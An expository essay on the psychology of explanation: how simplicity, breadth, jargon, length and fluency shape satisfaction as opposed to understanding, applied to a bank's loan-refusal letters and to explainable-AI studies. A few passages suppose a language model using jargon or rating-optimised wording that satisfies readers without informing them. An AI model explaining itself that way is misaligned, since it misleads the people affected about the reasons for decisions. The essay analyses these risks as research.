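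The same group then ran an experiment with six questions, such as why China's population kept rising under the one-child policy. For each question, they wrote two answers that gave different causes and a third that joined the two. For every question, people rated the joined answer higher than the average of its parts. They never rated it lower than either part, even when it contained more causes than readers had said a good answer should have.

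These results are consistent with the disease experiments. In Lombrozo's puzzles each disease was certain to produce its symptoms, so a second disease could not make them any more certain. But many things can influence a rise in population, and each further cause makes the rise seem more inevitable. *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation* describes a trade-off in which people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) found across four studies that people prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event being explained.

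Pacer and Lombrozo found in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* that people's preference for simpler explanations depends on the number of unexplained causes, not the total number of causes. An explanation can therefore gain intermediate steps without seeming less simple, as long as everything in it traces back to one starting point.

Adding a second cause makes an explanation more complete, but it can't make the explanation more probable, because both claims have to be true. Readers who rate an explanation's quality may not check whether its causes are real. One of the answers about China cited a falling death rate, though the death rate had risen slightly. Including the woman's debts improves the address explanation because the debts did lower her score. If the bank added a third reason that hadn't affected her score, the letter might well get a higher rating while being less accurate.

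### Breadth

A broad explanation covers many observations. In an experiment, the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, participants preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms, to explanations that covered one symptom each and to one that combined those three separate causes.

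Lombrozo pointed out that the participants might have been following the probabilities. If pregnancy, mononucleosis, a stomach virus and giving up exercise were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the last three would occur together in 0.1% of cases, making pregnancy a hundred times more likely. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants for their own estimates, and by these estimates the combination was less probable than the single cause in every scenario. The preference for breadth was therefore reasonable, but the experiment provides no evidence that people value breadth for itself.

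Accounting for one more observation makes an explanation more probable only if the observation is more likely under that explanation than under its rival. Suppose 80% of pregnant women are tired, compared with 20% of people who have a stomach virus. Learning that Cheryl is tired then makes the odds that she is pregnant rather than sick with a virus four times as high. If both figures were 80%, her tiredness would not favor either explanation, even if pregnancy explained it well.

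A broad explanation may predict things that nobody has looked for. *From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020) discusses an experiment in which people compared two explanations for why Lois painted her nails in the shower: she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, or she was obsessive-compulsive. The second explanation predicts many other habits that nobody has checked, and people tended to prefer the first. Unchecked predictions should not count for or against an explanation, but perhaps people treat them as false. People may also have preferred the first explanation because they think worrying about a rug is more common than a psychiatric disorder.

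People can undervalue breadth when an explanation's predictions are untested, and they overvalue it when they like an explanation for covering facts that its rivals cover equally well. "Your income is too low" could explain nearly any refusal by nearly any bank, but that breadth is not evidence that income was the reason for a particular refusal.

### Mechanism and function

In a 2023 study, laypeople wrote thousands of answers to "why" questions on a range of subjects and rated how satisfying such answers were. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether an answer gave a mechanism, meaning how a cause produces its effect, or a function, meaning what something is for. A satisfying answer to why kangaroos have long tails might describe how the tail develops or say that it helps the animal balance. The people who wrote the answers were better at judging how accurate their answers were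 than how satisfying others would find them.

Readers notice when part of a mechanism is missing. For example, the explanation "Leaves change color because their chlorophyll breaks down" omits why the chlorophyll breaks down. In the Reddit study, answers that seemed to have gaps got lower ratings (a correlation of −0.65), but answers with longer causal chains did not get higher ones (0.08). People seem to object when they sense a missing step, without giving credit for extra steps.

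A mechanism is useful evidence when the reader can check its parts. If someone claims that a drug works by blocking a certain enzyme, others can measure the enzyme. When nobody can check, the mechanism only adds another claim that must be true for the explanation to be right. The income explanation has a good mechanism for default, since lower earners plausibly do fall behind more often, but that mechanism doesn't show how the system assigned points.

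Psychologists who ran five studies with 852 participants concluded that people judge functional explanations largely by a simpler cue, how well a thing's form suits its purpose, and that they pay less attention to the mechanism once they know the function. This cue often works in biology, because natural selection tends to produce parts that suit a purpose. Elsewhere a good fit can be a coincidence or an afterthought. For example, the bank's wish to spare the woman a debt she can't repay would fit its refusal equally well if it had refused her for another reason. People ascribe purposes to machines too, so they may accept this kind of explanation from an automated system.

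### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a statement about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, especially the bad ones. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a similar preference in other sciences, for example when an explanation in biology contained irrelevant chemistry. They concluded that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, not just those that mention the brain.

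The usual objection is that readers may be making a reasonable guess. Most people meet neuroscience in textbooks and science journalism, where writers usually include it for a reason, so they may take it as a sign that the writer knows of deeper causes. If, for example, experts include such detail in 60% of their explanations and non-experts in 30%, the detail doubles the odds that the writer is an expert, and it is sensible to trust an expert more.

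This is a fair defense of readers who can't judge the reasoning. It works less well for circular explanations, because the fault is visible in the text and the writer's expertise doesn't make the argument less circular. The guess is also reliable only if people who don't understand the subject find the detail harder to produce. A program can easily mention the number of layers in a neural network in every letter it writes, whatever the reason for the decision. Once applicants receive letters like that, they can't use the detail to judge how well anyone understands the system.

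### Length

Added detail also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to rate longer explanations higher. Among the 24 Reddit answers, the correlation between word count and rated quality was 0.60. Controlling for the number of separate causes lowered it only to 0.52, so longer answers were not rated higher just because they gave more causes. Also controlling for how well written readers thought the answers were lowered it to 0.26, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few answers.

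These figures show that much of the apparent preference for length overlaps with a preference for other things that longer answers tend to have. They don't show that length has no effect. Readers also thought the longer answers were better written, so the last step may have removed part of the effect of length itself. The experiment with joined answers can't settle the question either, because the joined answers had more causes as well as more words, and a proper test would add only words.

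The length of an explanation is evidence that it is true only to the extent that the extra words contain something a reader can check. Otherwise, a longer explanation is slightly less likely to be true, because it usually makes more claims and any of them could be false.

### The Bayesian account

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that many of these preferences are parts of a single calculation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation E in light of some facts x. If one takes logarithms, its parts add up, and they can be grouped like this (leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation):

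> log p(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual factors

Descriptiveness is how well an explanation predicts each fact separately, measured as the sum of log p(xᵢ | E) over the facts. Co-explanation is how much better the explanation predicts the facts together than its separate predictions would suggest. It is measured as the log of the ratio of p(x | E) to the product of the separate probabilities p(xᵢ | E). Theoretical values, such as simplicity, do not depend on the facts at hand. Contextual factors cover background knowledge about what kinds of explanation tend to be right in a given setting.

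Suppose a second bank refuses the woman in the same week. Perhaps both banks use the same outdated credit file. Each might then have a 50% chance of refusing her, but they would usually make the same decision, and both would refuse her 40% of the time. Or perhaps each bank has strict rules of its own. Each might then have a 60% chance of refusing her, independently of the other, so both would refuse her 36% of the time.

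The strict-rules explanation is more descriptive, because it gives each refusal a probability of 60%, compared with 50% for the credit-file explanation. But the credit-file explanation does better on co-explanation, because it links the two banks' decisions. It gives two refusals a probability of 40%, which is 1.6 times the 25% expected if the decisions were independent. This puts it slightly ahead of the strict-rules explanation, which gives two refusals a probability of 36% (60% × 60%). If outdated files are half as common as pairs of strict banks, however, the prior puts the strict-rules explanation ahead, by 36 to 20.

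In Lombrozo's disease puzzles, both explanations give the symptoms a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so descriptiveness and co-explanation are zero for both, and the answer depends entirely on the prior. The same is true when people choose between Cheryl's pregnancy and three separate causes, if each is certain to produce its symptoms. The apparent preference for breadth in that experiment would then be a preference for the more probable set of causes.

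On this account, people err when they weight the parts unequally, because Bayes' rule weights them equally. Someone who gives co-explanation too much weight compared with descriptiveness will overgeneralize, forcing every case into one pattern and ignoring the exceptions. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain many conspiracy theories in a similar way. These theories account for odd facts that the official story leaves out and connect events that otherwise look unrelated. Believers tend to give too little weight to simplicity or to background reasons for trusting institutions. The theories become less simple as they add hidden machinery to explain contrary evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, so an explanation is not wrong just because it connects a great deal.

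They also apply the idea to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In an example that Lombrozo cites, people thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all. The invasion makes a better story, but it adds another event that has to happen. Irrelevant neuroscience has the same problem when a reader takes it as part of the explanation. It does not help to predict the finding, and it could be false, so it can only lower the probability that the whole explanation is true.

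The account constrains priors much less. Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow that the right amount of simplicity varies by subject, and that it can be measured by counting causes, parameters or even words. One could therefore defend many odd preferences by choosing a suitable prior. Errors are easiest to identify with the account when the probabilities are known. The students who favored a single disease by a factor of 4 had been given the base rates, which already reflected how rare it was to have two diseases, so giving extra weight to simplicity counted that rarity twice. Without base rates, the same extra weight might have been sensible. The paper also proposes a way to organize earlier findings, and reports no new experiment to test whether people combine the parts in this way.

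A single refusal letter gives a bank applicant almost no evidence for deciding whether she was refused for low income or for a short time at her address. A system that used either reason would have refused her. Because the refusal fits both explanations about equally well, she can only choose between them using her prior beliefs. Most people know that banks care about income, and few would guess that they care about how long someone has lived in one place. Her preference for the income explanation would be reasonable given what she knows, but still wrong. To separate the two, she would need another fact, such as the result of a second application with a higher salary and the same address.

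## How clarity, satisfaction and understanding come apart

The woman could truthfully say that she followed the income explanation and that it answered her question, and still wrongly predict that a higher salary would get her the loan.

This is possible because clarity, satisfaction and understanding are different things:

- **Clarity** is being able to follow the words of an explanation and see how its statements connect. A clarity rating is the reader's own judgment of this.
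- **Satisfaction** is the feeling that the explanation has answered the question.
- **Understanding** is being able to predict or correctly explain what the system does. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, count a person as understanding a model if she can see which attributes cause its decisions and can predict how a change would alter them.

Any one of the three can occur without the other two:

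| What the person has | Example |
|---|---|
| Clarity only | The bank writes that it refused the application because the score was too low. The woman follows every word, but she still wants to know why and can't predict anything. |
| Satisfaction only | The bank blames "an adverse attribution in the scoring ensemble." She can't follow this, but it sounds like a reason and she lets the matter rest. |
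| Understanding only | A broker who has filed hundreds of applications can predict most of the bank's decisions. He asks why time at an address counts, and gets a technical reply that he can't follow and that leaves him none the wiser. |

It may seem odd that an explanation could satisfy someone who can't follow it, but there is good experimental evidence that this happens.

### Jargon in circular explanations

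Psychologists had found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while science communication researchers had found that it makes them harder to comprehend. But the psychologists tended to add jargon to poor explanations and ask about satisfaction, whereas the communication researchers tended to replace plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and ask about comprehensibility. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) varied these factors systematically in nine experiments with 6,698 participants.

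In each of the first three experiments, over 700 people read short explanations of three phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Each person saw one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon replacing some of the plain words, which kept the length about the same. They rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was on seven-point scales.

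The first experiment used circular explanations. The plain explanation for candy only restated that crushing it can result in visible light, while the jargon version referred to colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves." Explanations in the second experiment gave part of a mechanism, and those in the third gave a complete one, describing each step between cause and effect. The table shows how many points the jargon added or took away compared with the plain version.

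| Explanation | Use of jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Replaces plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Partial | Replaces plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Partial | Added | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Complete | Replaces plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |

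Satisfaction and clarity scores can therefore rank the same two texts in opposite orders. If a bank wrote a letter with a circular explanation in plain and technical versions, applicants would probably rate the technical one as more satisfying and the plain one as clearer. Averaging the two scores would not help much, because by the figures in the table, replacing plain words with jargon would leave the average almost unchanged, and adding jargon would raise it by about 0.3 points. The scores conflict only when the explanation is circular, since replacing plain words with jargon in a complete explanation lowers both.

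Circular explanations with added jargon scored about 3.5 for satisfaction, above the plain circular ones (about 2.8) but below the plain complete ones (about 4.4). The comparison between circular and complete texts is rough because different people rated them, but it suggests that developers can still use satisfaction ratings to tell a full explanation from an empty one with technical terms in it. The ratings are less useful when all the available explanations are empty.

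### Why jargon satisfies

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. One of their texts attributes bladder cancer to the effect of scented candles on "base excision repair." A reader may assume that this process links candles to cancer, although she couldn't say what base excision repair is.

In one study, 1,014 people rated how satisfying an explanation was and how large its gaps were. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made the gaps seem smaller. In complete explanations, jargon had no clear effect on satisfaction and a weaker effect on perceived gaps. Statistically, the change in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction.

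Another possible reason is that jargon makes the writer seem more expert, and readers are satisfied because they trust experts. Jargon made the writer seem more expert for both complete and circular explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason, though it may contribute, since jargon raised it more for the circular explanations.

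Readers might also have learned something from the technical terms. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis." People still found the circular explanations more satisfying when they contained these invented words. Some texts still included meaningful words such as "repair," so in the next experiment the researchers removed those too and presented the explanations as social media posts to 1,012 people. The invented words raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points, and differences in perceived gaps accounted for all of the increase. The effect was smaller than with real jargon, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

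Participants in these analyses rated the gaps and their satisfaction together, so liking an explanation may have led them to report fewer gaps in it. Better evidence comes from two experiments in which Cruz and Lombrozo tried to make people notice the gaps.

### Two ways to correct the effect

In one experiment, people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question (such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate), and rated the explanation again. Only the complete explanation contained the answer. In the other experiment, people rated circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena, and rated the originals again.

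Both tasks cut the advantage of jargon in circular explanations from about one point to about half a point. After writing their own explanations, people were 0.42 points less satisfied with the originals that had jargon and 0.13 points more satisfied with the plain ones. This supports the idea that jargon had been hiding a gap in the explanations, but about half of its effect remained even though participants had just struggled with what the jargon was supposed to explain. Satisfaction with complete explanations also fell slightly after the follow-up question, so a fall in satisfaction is not enough to identify an empty explanation.

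Reading jargon also made people think they could explain the phenomenon well themselves, but they used jargon in only 22% of their own explanations. Other people preferred the explanations that kept the jargon to those by writers who had read only plain texts. Explanations that dropped the jargon had no significant advantage over the plain-text group's. Before writing, at least, people who went on to drop the jargon were poor at predicting which of their explanations others would like. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected readers of jargon to overestimate the quality of their explanations, but these readers underestimated it. The finding about poor predictions therefore comes from an exploratory analysis and is less secure than the effect on satisfaction.

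Cruz and Lombrozo don't think being satisfied by jargon is necessarily irrational. An unfamiliar term can stand for knowledge that someone else has, and in the first three experiments jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert. Consulting one is sensible if the term is relevant and some expert does understand it. The woman could take "adverse attribution" to her bank's analysts, and they might be able to explain it. If a language model had used the phrase because people like such phrases, the analysts might have nothing to tell her. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models could learn to use jargon in this way, but they did not test this.

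### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their ability to explain things even when nobody has given them jargon. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper works. Then they wrote explanations of four of these, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

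Participants rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain their illusion of understanding.

One proposed reason people overestimate how well they understand a device is that they can name its parts and so think they know how the parts work together, much as someone might mistake a technical term for the missing step in an explanation. Another is that it is hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete. A person either can or can't name the capital of France, but can always describe how a zipper works in more detail. People also rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom discover how little they know.

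The usual interpretation of the fall in ratings is that trying to explain something reveals gaps in one's knowledge of it. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not tried to explain, such as how snow forms. Part of the fall is therefore a general loss of confidence, so its size does not exactly measure how much someone had overestimated their knowledge of zippers.

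Meyers's thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), concludes that both effects occur. The fall in ratings was related to how much people had overestimated their understanding, but only for the things they explained. The thesis also reports the illusion for familiar movie plots, contrary to the earlier research, but not for common procedures.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that after people wrote their own explanations of a phenomenon, their ratings of how well they could explain it fell by 0.42 points if the original explanation they had read contained jargon and rose by 0.17 if it did not. A general loss of confidence can't easily account for this, because it should have lowered ratings in both cases.

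### The illusion with a loan-risk model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who used an explained AI system. Participants acted as private lenders on a loan website, where a machine-learning model predicted each applicant's risk of default. The explanation showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the predicted risk from the average of 32%. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

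The researchers ran the study online with 107 crowd workers and, in a slightly shorter form, with 40 people under supervision. After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Crowd workers | Supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | 4.33 | stage omitted |
| Saw predictions with explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
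| Predicted the model's output in eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw the correct answers | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel they understood the model better. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. Once they saw this, they rated their understanding lower than before seeing any explanations.

Writing down how the model worked significantly lowered the ratings given by supervised participants, but not those given by crowd workers. The supervised participants spent almost 11 minutes writing, compared with under 7 for the crowd workers, so the exercise may only work on people who make an effort. This matters to developers because they often collect ratings online from people who have little reason to try hard.

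Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study does not show how much they taught, or that they were useless. Almost anyone would also lower their rating after learning that they had got most of the answers wrong. But people who rated themselves above 4 did only slightly better than chance, even though a 4 was supposed to mean that a person understood the relative importance of the different facts.

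### Explanations from chatbots

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether getting an explanation from a chatbot enlarges the illusion. They randomly assigned 102 university students to three groups and gave them four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customized ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing their source. The third group read no explanations. All the students rated how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated it.

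The chatbot group's ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than those of students who read the same texts directly (p = 0.03) and 0.90 points more than those of students who read nothing (p < 0.001). These figures imply that reading the texts directly enlarged the fall by about 0.36 points. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the students who read the texts directly. Their explanations were less accurate too, according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the experiment.

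Both groups received the same texts, so the content can't account for the difference. People may count information they can easily get elsewhere as their own knowledge, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests about both search engines and AI. Another possible reason is that the students read the chatbot's answers less carefully, which would also explain why they wrote less. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the chatbot group differed both in having asked the questions and in knowing that an AI had answered. Each group had about 34 students, so the difference between the two groups that read the texts needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

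### Fluency

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. People use it as a cue to truth, and are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or in an easy-to-read font. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, points out that this is somewhat reasonable. People often find a subject easy because they have a lot of experience with it, and experience tends to make them more accurate.

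Nguyen cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones. Suppose that 70% of the statements a person has heard before are true, and half of those she hasn't heard are true. She then has some reason to believe a statement that feels familiar. But if someone has been repeating falsehoods to her, so that only 30% of the familiar statements are true, the same feeling should make her more doubtful.

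In the loan case, fluency would lead readers to favor the wrong letter, the one that cites income, because its explanation fits what most people already believe about banks and is easier to follow than the one about the address.

Satisfaction can't depend only on how easy an explanation is to process. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations less comprehensible, probably because unfamiliar words are hard to process. Yet it made circular explanations more satisfying, apparently because the impression that something had filled the gap in the explanation outweighed the extra difficulty.

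### Nguyen's argument about clarity

Nguyen argues that people's reliance on feelings of this kind leaves them open to manipulation. He uses "clarity" for the feeling that goes with understanding, whether or not one really understands. This is closer to satisfaction than to a clarity rating, and a text full of jargon might produce it. His argument goes as follows:

1. People have too little time and attention to get to the bottom of most questions, so they need a rough signal that they have thought enough.
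2. The feeling of clarity is one such signal. Confusion prompts people to keep inquiring, and clarity lets them stop.
3. People can have the feeling without the understanding. The signal could not be quick otherwise, because confirming that one fully understands would take the long investigation that it saves.
4. Someone else can produce the feeling on purpose.
5. That person can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find what is wrong.

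Nguyen supports the fourth step by describing the experience of understanding, in which scattered facts fit together and it becomes easy to classify new cases and explain them to others. A manipulator can design a set of ideas to give people this experience, and has an advantage over an honest writer because the ideas don't have to be true. They only have to feel clear long enough that people stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

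Nobody has to intend the deception. Nguyen describes a university where he worked that coded students' test scores as evidence for official "learning outcomes." When he entered new scores, a database updated the evidence for his department's and the university's outcomes. This made it easy to justify a course in terms everyone at the institution accepted, and so easy not to ask whether the scores measured a good education. The university had ordinary administrative reasons for the system, but if institutions keep a system partly because people find it compelling, Nguyen counts that effect as one of its functions. By the same reasoning, a bank that kept whichever refusal letters satisfied applicants most could end up with letters that discourage questions.

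The second step has the least evidence behind it. Research on fluency shows that people more readily accept claims that are easy to process, but they may still investigate a claim they accept. In the earlier experiments on curiosity, people who were more satisfied with an answer did not lose more interest in the question. Jargon made readers both more satisfied and more willing to consult an expert. These two results count against a simple link between feeling satisfied and ending inquiry, but they aren't conclusive because they rely on what people said they would like to know or do. Nguyen presents the second step as a plausible supposition that needs more empirical study.

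### How serious the danger is

A critic can accept that people stop inquiring when things feel clear but argue that this usually does little harm. Everyone has to stop somewhere, and someone who stops early can often ask an expert later if the question becomes important. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) observes that most people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, that scientists' explanations may not be so different, and that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on understanding beyond their own. If most of what people hear is true, the feeling of clarity will mislead them less often than it helps, and they can learn to trust it less when it does mislead them.

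This is a strong argument against ignoring the feeling altogether. Nguyen also regards the shortcut as a reasonable response to limited time. He worries about settings where someone has an interest in producing the feeling and people don't find out when it has misled them. People quickly find out that a theory of bridge-building is wrong if the bridges fall down, but laypeople have no such check on many moral, political and scientific claims.

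The strength of this reply therefore depends on how often people discover their mistakes. A loan officer who sees hundreds of decisions might notice that the system keeps refusing applicants with good incomes, but an applicant who sees only her own letter has almost no chance of noticing. If the income explanation satisfies her, she has no particular reason to consult an expert.

Nguyen recommends that people learn to be suspicious of ideas that are too pleasant and effortless. This could protect them from some manipulation, but it would also make them doubt clear explanations that are true. Trying to use an explanation is a more selective test, although it catches some faults better than others. Asking follow-up questions or trying to explain something can expose a gap, but the income explanation has no obvious gap. If the bank asked the woman what a higher salary would do, she could answer,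 and answering might make her more confident. Similarly, the crowd workers in the loan-risk study hardly changed their ratings while they wrote down how the model worked and predicted its output. Their ratings fell only when they saw what the model had predicted.

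## How people interpret an explanation of a machine's decision

People learn to interpret explanations by talking with other people. When someone reads a bank's letter explaining a machine's decision, they bring the same habits to it. These habits affect which reasons they look for and what they take those reasons to mean.

### Habits from conversation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified four findings he thought the field had missed.

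People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the thing that didn't happen the foil. A good answer cites a difference between the two cases. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so the number of legs can't explain why the program called something a fly rather than a beetle. The number of eyes can, because in his simplified scheme flies have five and beetles have two.

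Like the number of legs, the woman's income can't explain why the bank refused her and approved the people who barely passed. She got 21 points for it, and they averaged 20. The CFPB's two methods use different foils, which is why one puts her address first and the other her debts. She may have another foil in mind, such as a smaller loan or a sister whom the same bank approved. People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller points out that a system may then have to infer it. If the bank's letter uses a different foil from hers, it can be accurate without answering her question.

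People also expect an explanation to select a few causes. Psychologists counted over 20 events and 30 causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, but anyone explaining the accident would mention only one or two. People tend to choose unusual causes. They say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to picture someone making a different choice. The woman might therefore blame her decision to ask for so much money, even though the bank's system doesn't score the size of the loan.

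Leaving causes out of an explanation has drawbacks. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a system that recommended songs. Users formed the best mental models from explanations that were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification. A short, honest letter explaining a decision may therefore be poorly received.

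Miller's third finding is that people prefer causes to statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. This preference is a problem when the decision comes from a system that learned correlations. Suppose the system found that people who had recently moved defaulted more often, but had no record of why. That correlation would be the real reason it marked the woman down, but the income explanation would sound more like a reason because it comes with a mechanism.

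Miller uses a bag of red balls to separate two easily confused questions. The fact that all the balls in the bag are red explains why someone drew a red one, but not why a particular ball is red. Similarly, a correlation between moving and defaulting can explain why the system took points off, though it may not explain why people who move default more often.

Finally, explanations are social. The explainer chooses what to mention based on what the listener seems to know, and the listener can ask for more, neither of which is possible with a form letter. Miller also counts agreement with prior beliefs among the main criteria people use to judge explanations, which again favors the income explanation.

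Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining things to one another. Miller offered it as a starting point for AI, and other researchers have since tested whether people show some of the same habits when they interpret explanations of a machine's decisions.

### Expecting the system to agree

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed a mathematical theory of how people interpret saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an AI's decision. If an AI labels a photograph "dog," the map might highlight the snout.

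According to the theory, people who have no explanation expect the AI to decide as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and they favor the label whose map is most similar. Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

> P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the map. P(c | x) is the probability a person assigned, before seeing the map, to the AI having chosen that label. The likelihood p(e | c, x) measures how well the person thinks the map fits the label. The sum runs over all the labels under consideration, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

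The likelihood depends on similarity:

> p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]
>
> sim = Σ eᵢhᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² √Σhᵢ²)

In the second line, eᵢ is the value of pixel i in the AI's map and hᵢ is its value in the map the person would have drawn for that label. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalize less from one thing to another as the two become less similar. The number λ sets how steep this decline is and is the only part of the model the researchers adjusted to fit people's answers.

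Suppose a photograph shows a toaster, and people think there is an 80% chance that the AI called it a toaster and a 20% chance that it called it a quill. The AI's map has a similarity of 0.9 to the map they would draw for a quill and 0.2 to the one they would draw for a toaster. If λ is 3, the AI's map fits "quill" about eight times as well, and the probability of "quill" rises from 20% to 67%. If the similarities were swapped, the probability of "quill" would fall to 3%.

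To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a neural network had labeled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given, and one of the two was always the photograph's correct label. Forty-one people chose without maps and 46 with them. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to get the human maps.

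In 73% of their predictions without the AI's maps, people expected the network to choose the correct label, although it had been right about only a third of the photographs. The maps improved their predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but made them about 3 points worse when it was right. People did worse with the map than without it on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The theory predicted these results well. Across the photographs, the rank correlation between how often people predicted the network correctly and how often the theory predicted they would was 0.86. Some of that agreement arises because the model takes its starting probabilities from the answers of people who saw no maps. But the full model predicted people's answers significantly better than those starting probabilities alone (p = 0.006), so including the comparison of maps improves the predictions.

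The evidence that people expect the AI to agree with them is weaker. Participants might have assumed instead that AI is usually accurate, and with easy photographs both assumptions lead to the same guesses.

### What this suggests about ratings

Yang and colleagues asked people what the AI had decided, not how much they liked its explanation. Their theory still suggests a hypothesis about ratings, which the experiment did not test. Users may find an explanation that matches their own reasoning easier to accept than a faithful account of reasoning that no person would use. If so, users in the loan case would favor the income explanation, because most people would probably look at income if they were deciding on a loan.

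If the hypothesis is right, developers who select explanations for high ratings could discard the most useful ones. The maps helped people when the network was wrong, probably because they highlighted regions that people would not have chosen. A more natural-looking map would have hidden this sign of an error. In the toaster example, people who saw a map highlighting the toaster would be almost certain that the AI had answered "toaster," even if its answer was "quill."

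People penalize some bad explanations. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 participants, errors in a self-driving car's explanations made people less satisfied with the explanations and less comfortable relying on the car. Participants also rated its driving ability lower, although it drove the same way. However, a loan applicant can't check an explanation the way a passenger can by looking at the road.

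### Explaining machines by their purposes

People usually explain what someone does by citing that person's goal, as in "Mary opened the fridge to get some milk." In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also like such explanations of a car's behavior.

In the first study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and answered four questions about one of the cars. They described what it did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, said what had influenced it, and suggested changes that would have made it act differently. Even when they only had to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers contained phrases that implied a purpose, such as "in order to."

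Another 382 people rated the answers to the other three questions. The best predictor of an answer's rated quality, which combined satisfaction, completeness and detail, was how much it seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was also the best predictor of whether people thought the answer helped them judge when to trust the car.

This is good evidence that people find purposes satisfying, but answers to the question about purpose got about the same ratings as answers to the question about influences. Also, unlike the raters, the writers knew where the car was going, so an answer that mentioned the car's goal may have pleased raters partly because it told them something new.

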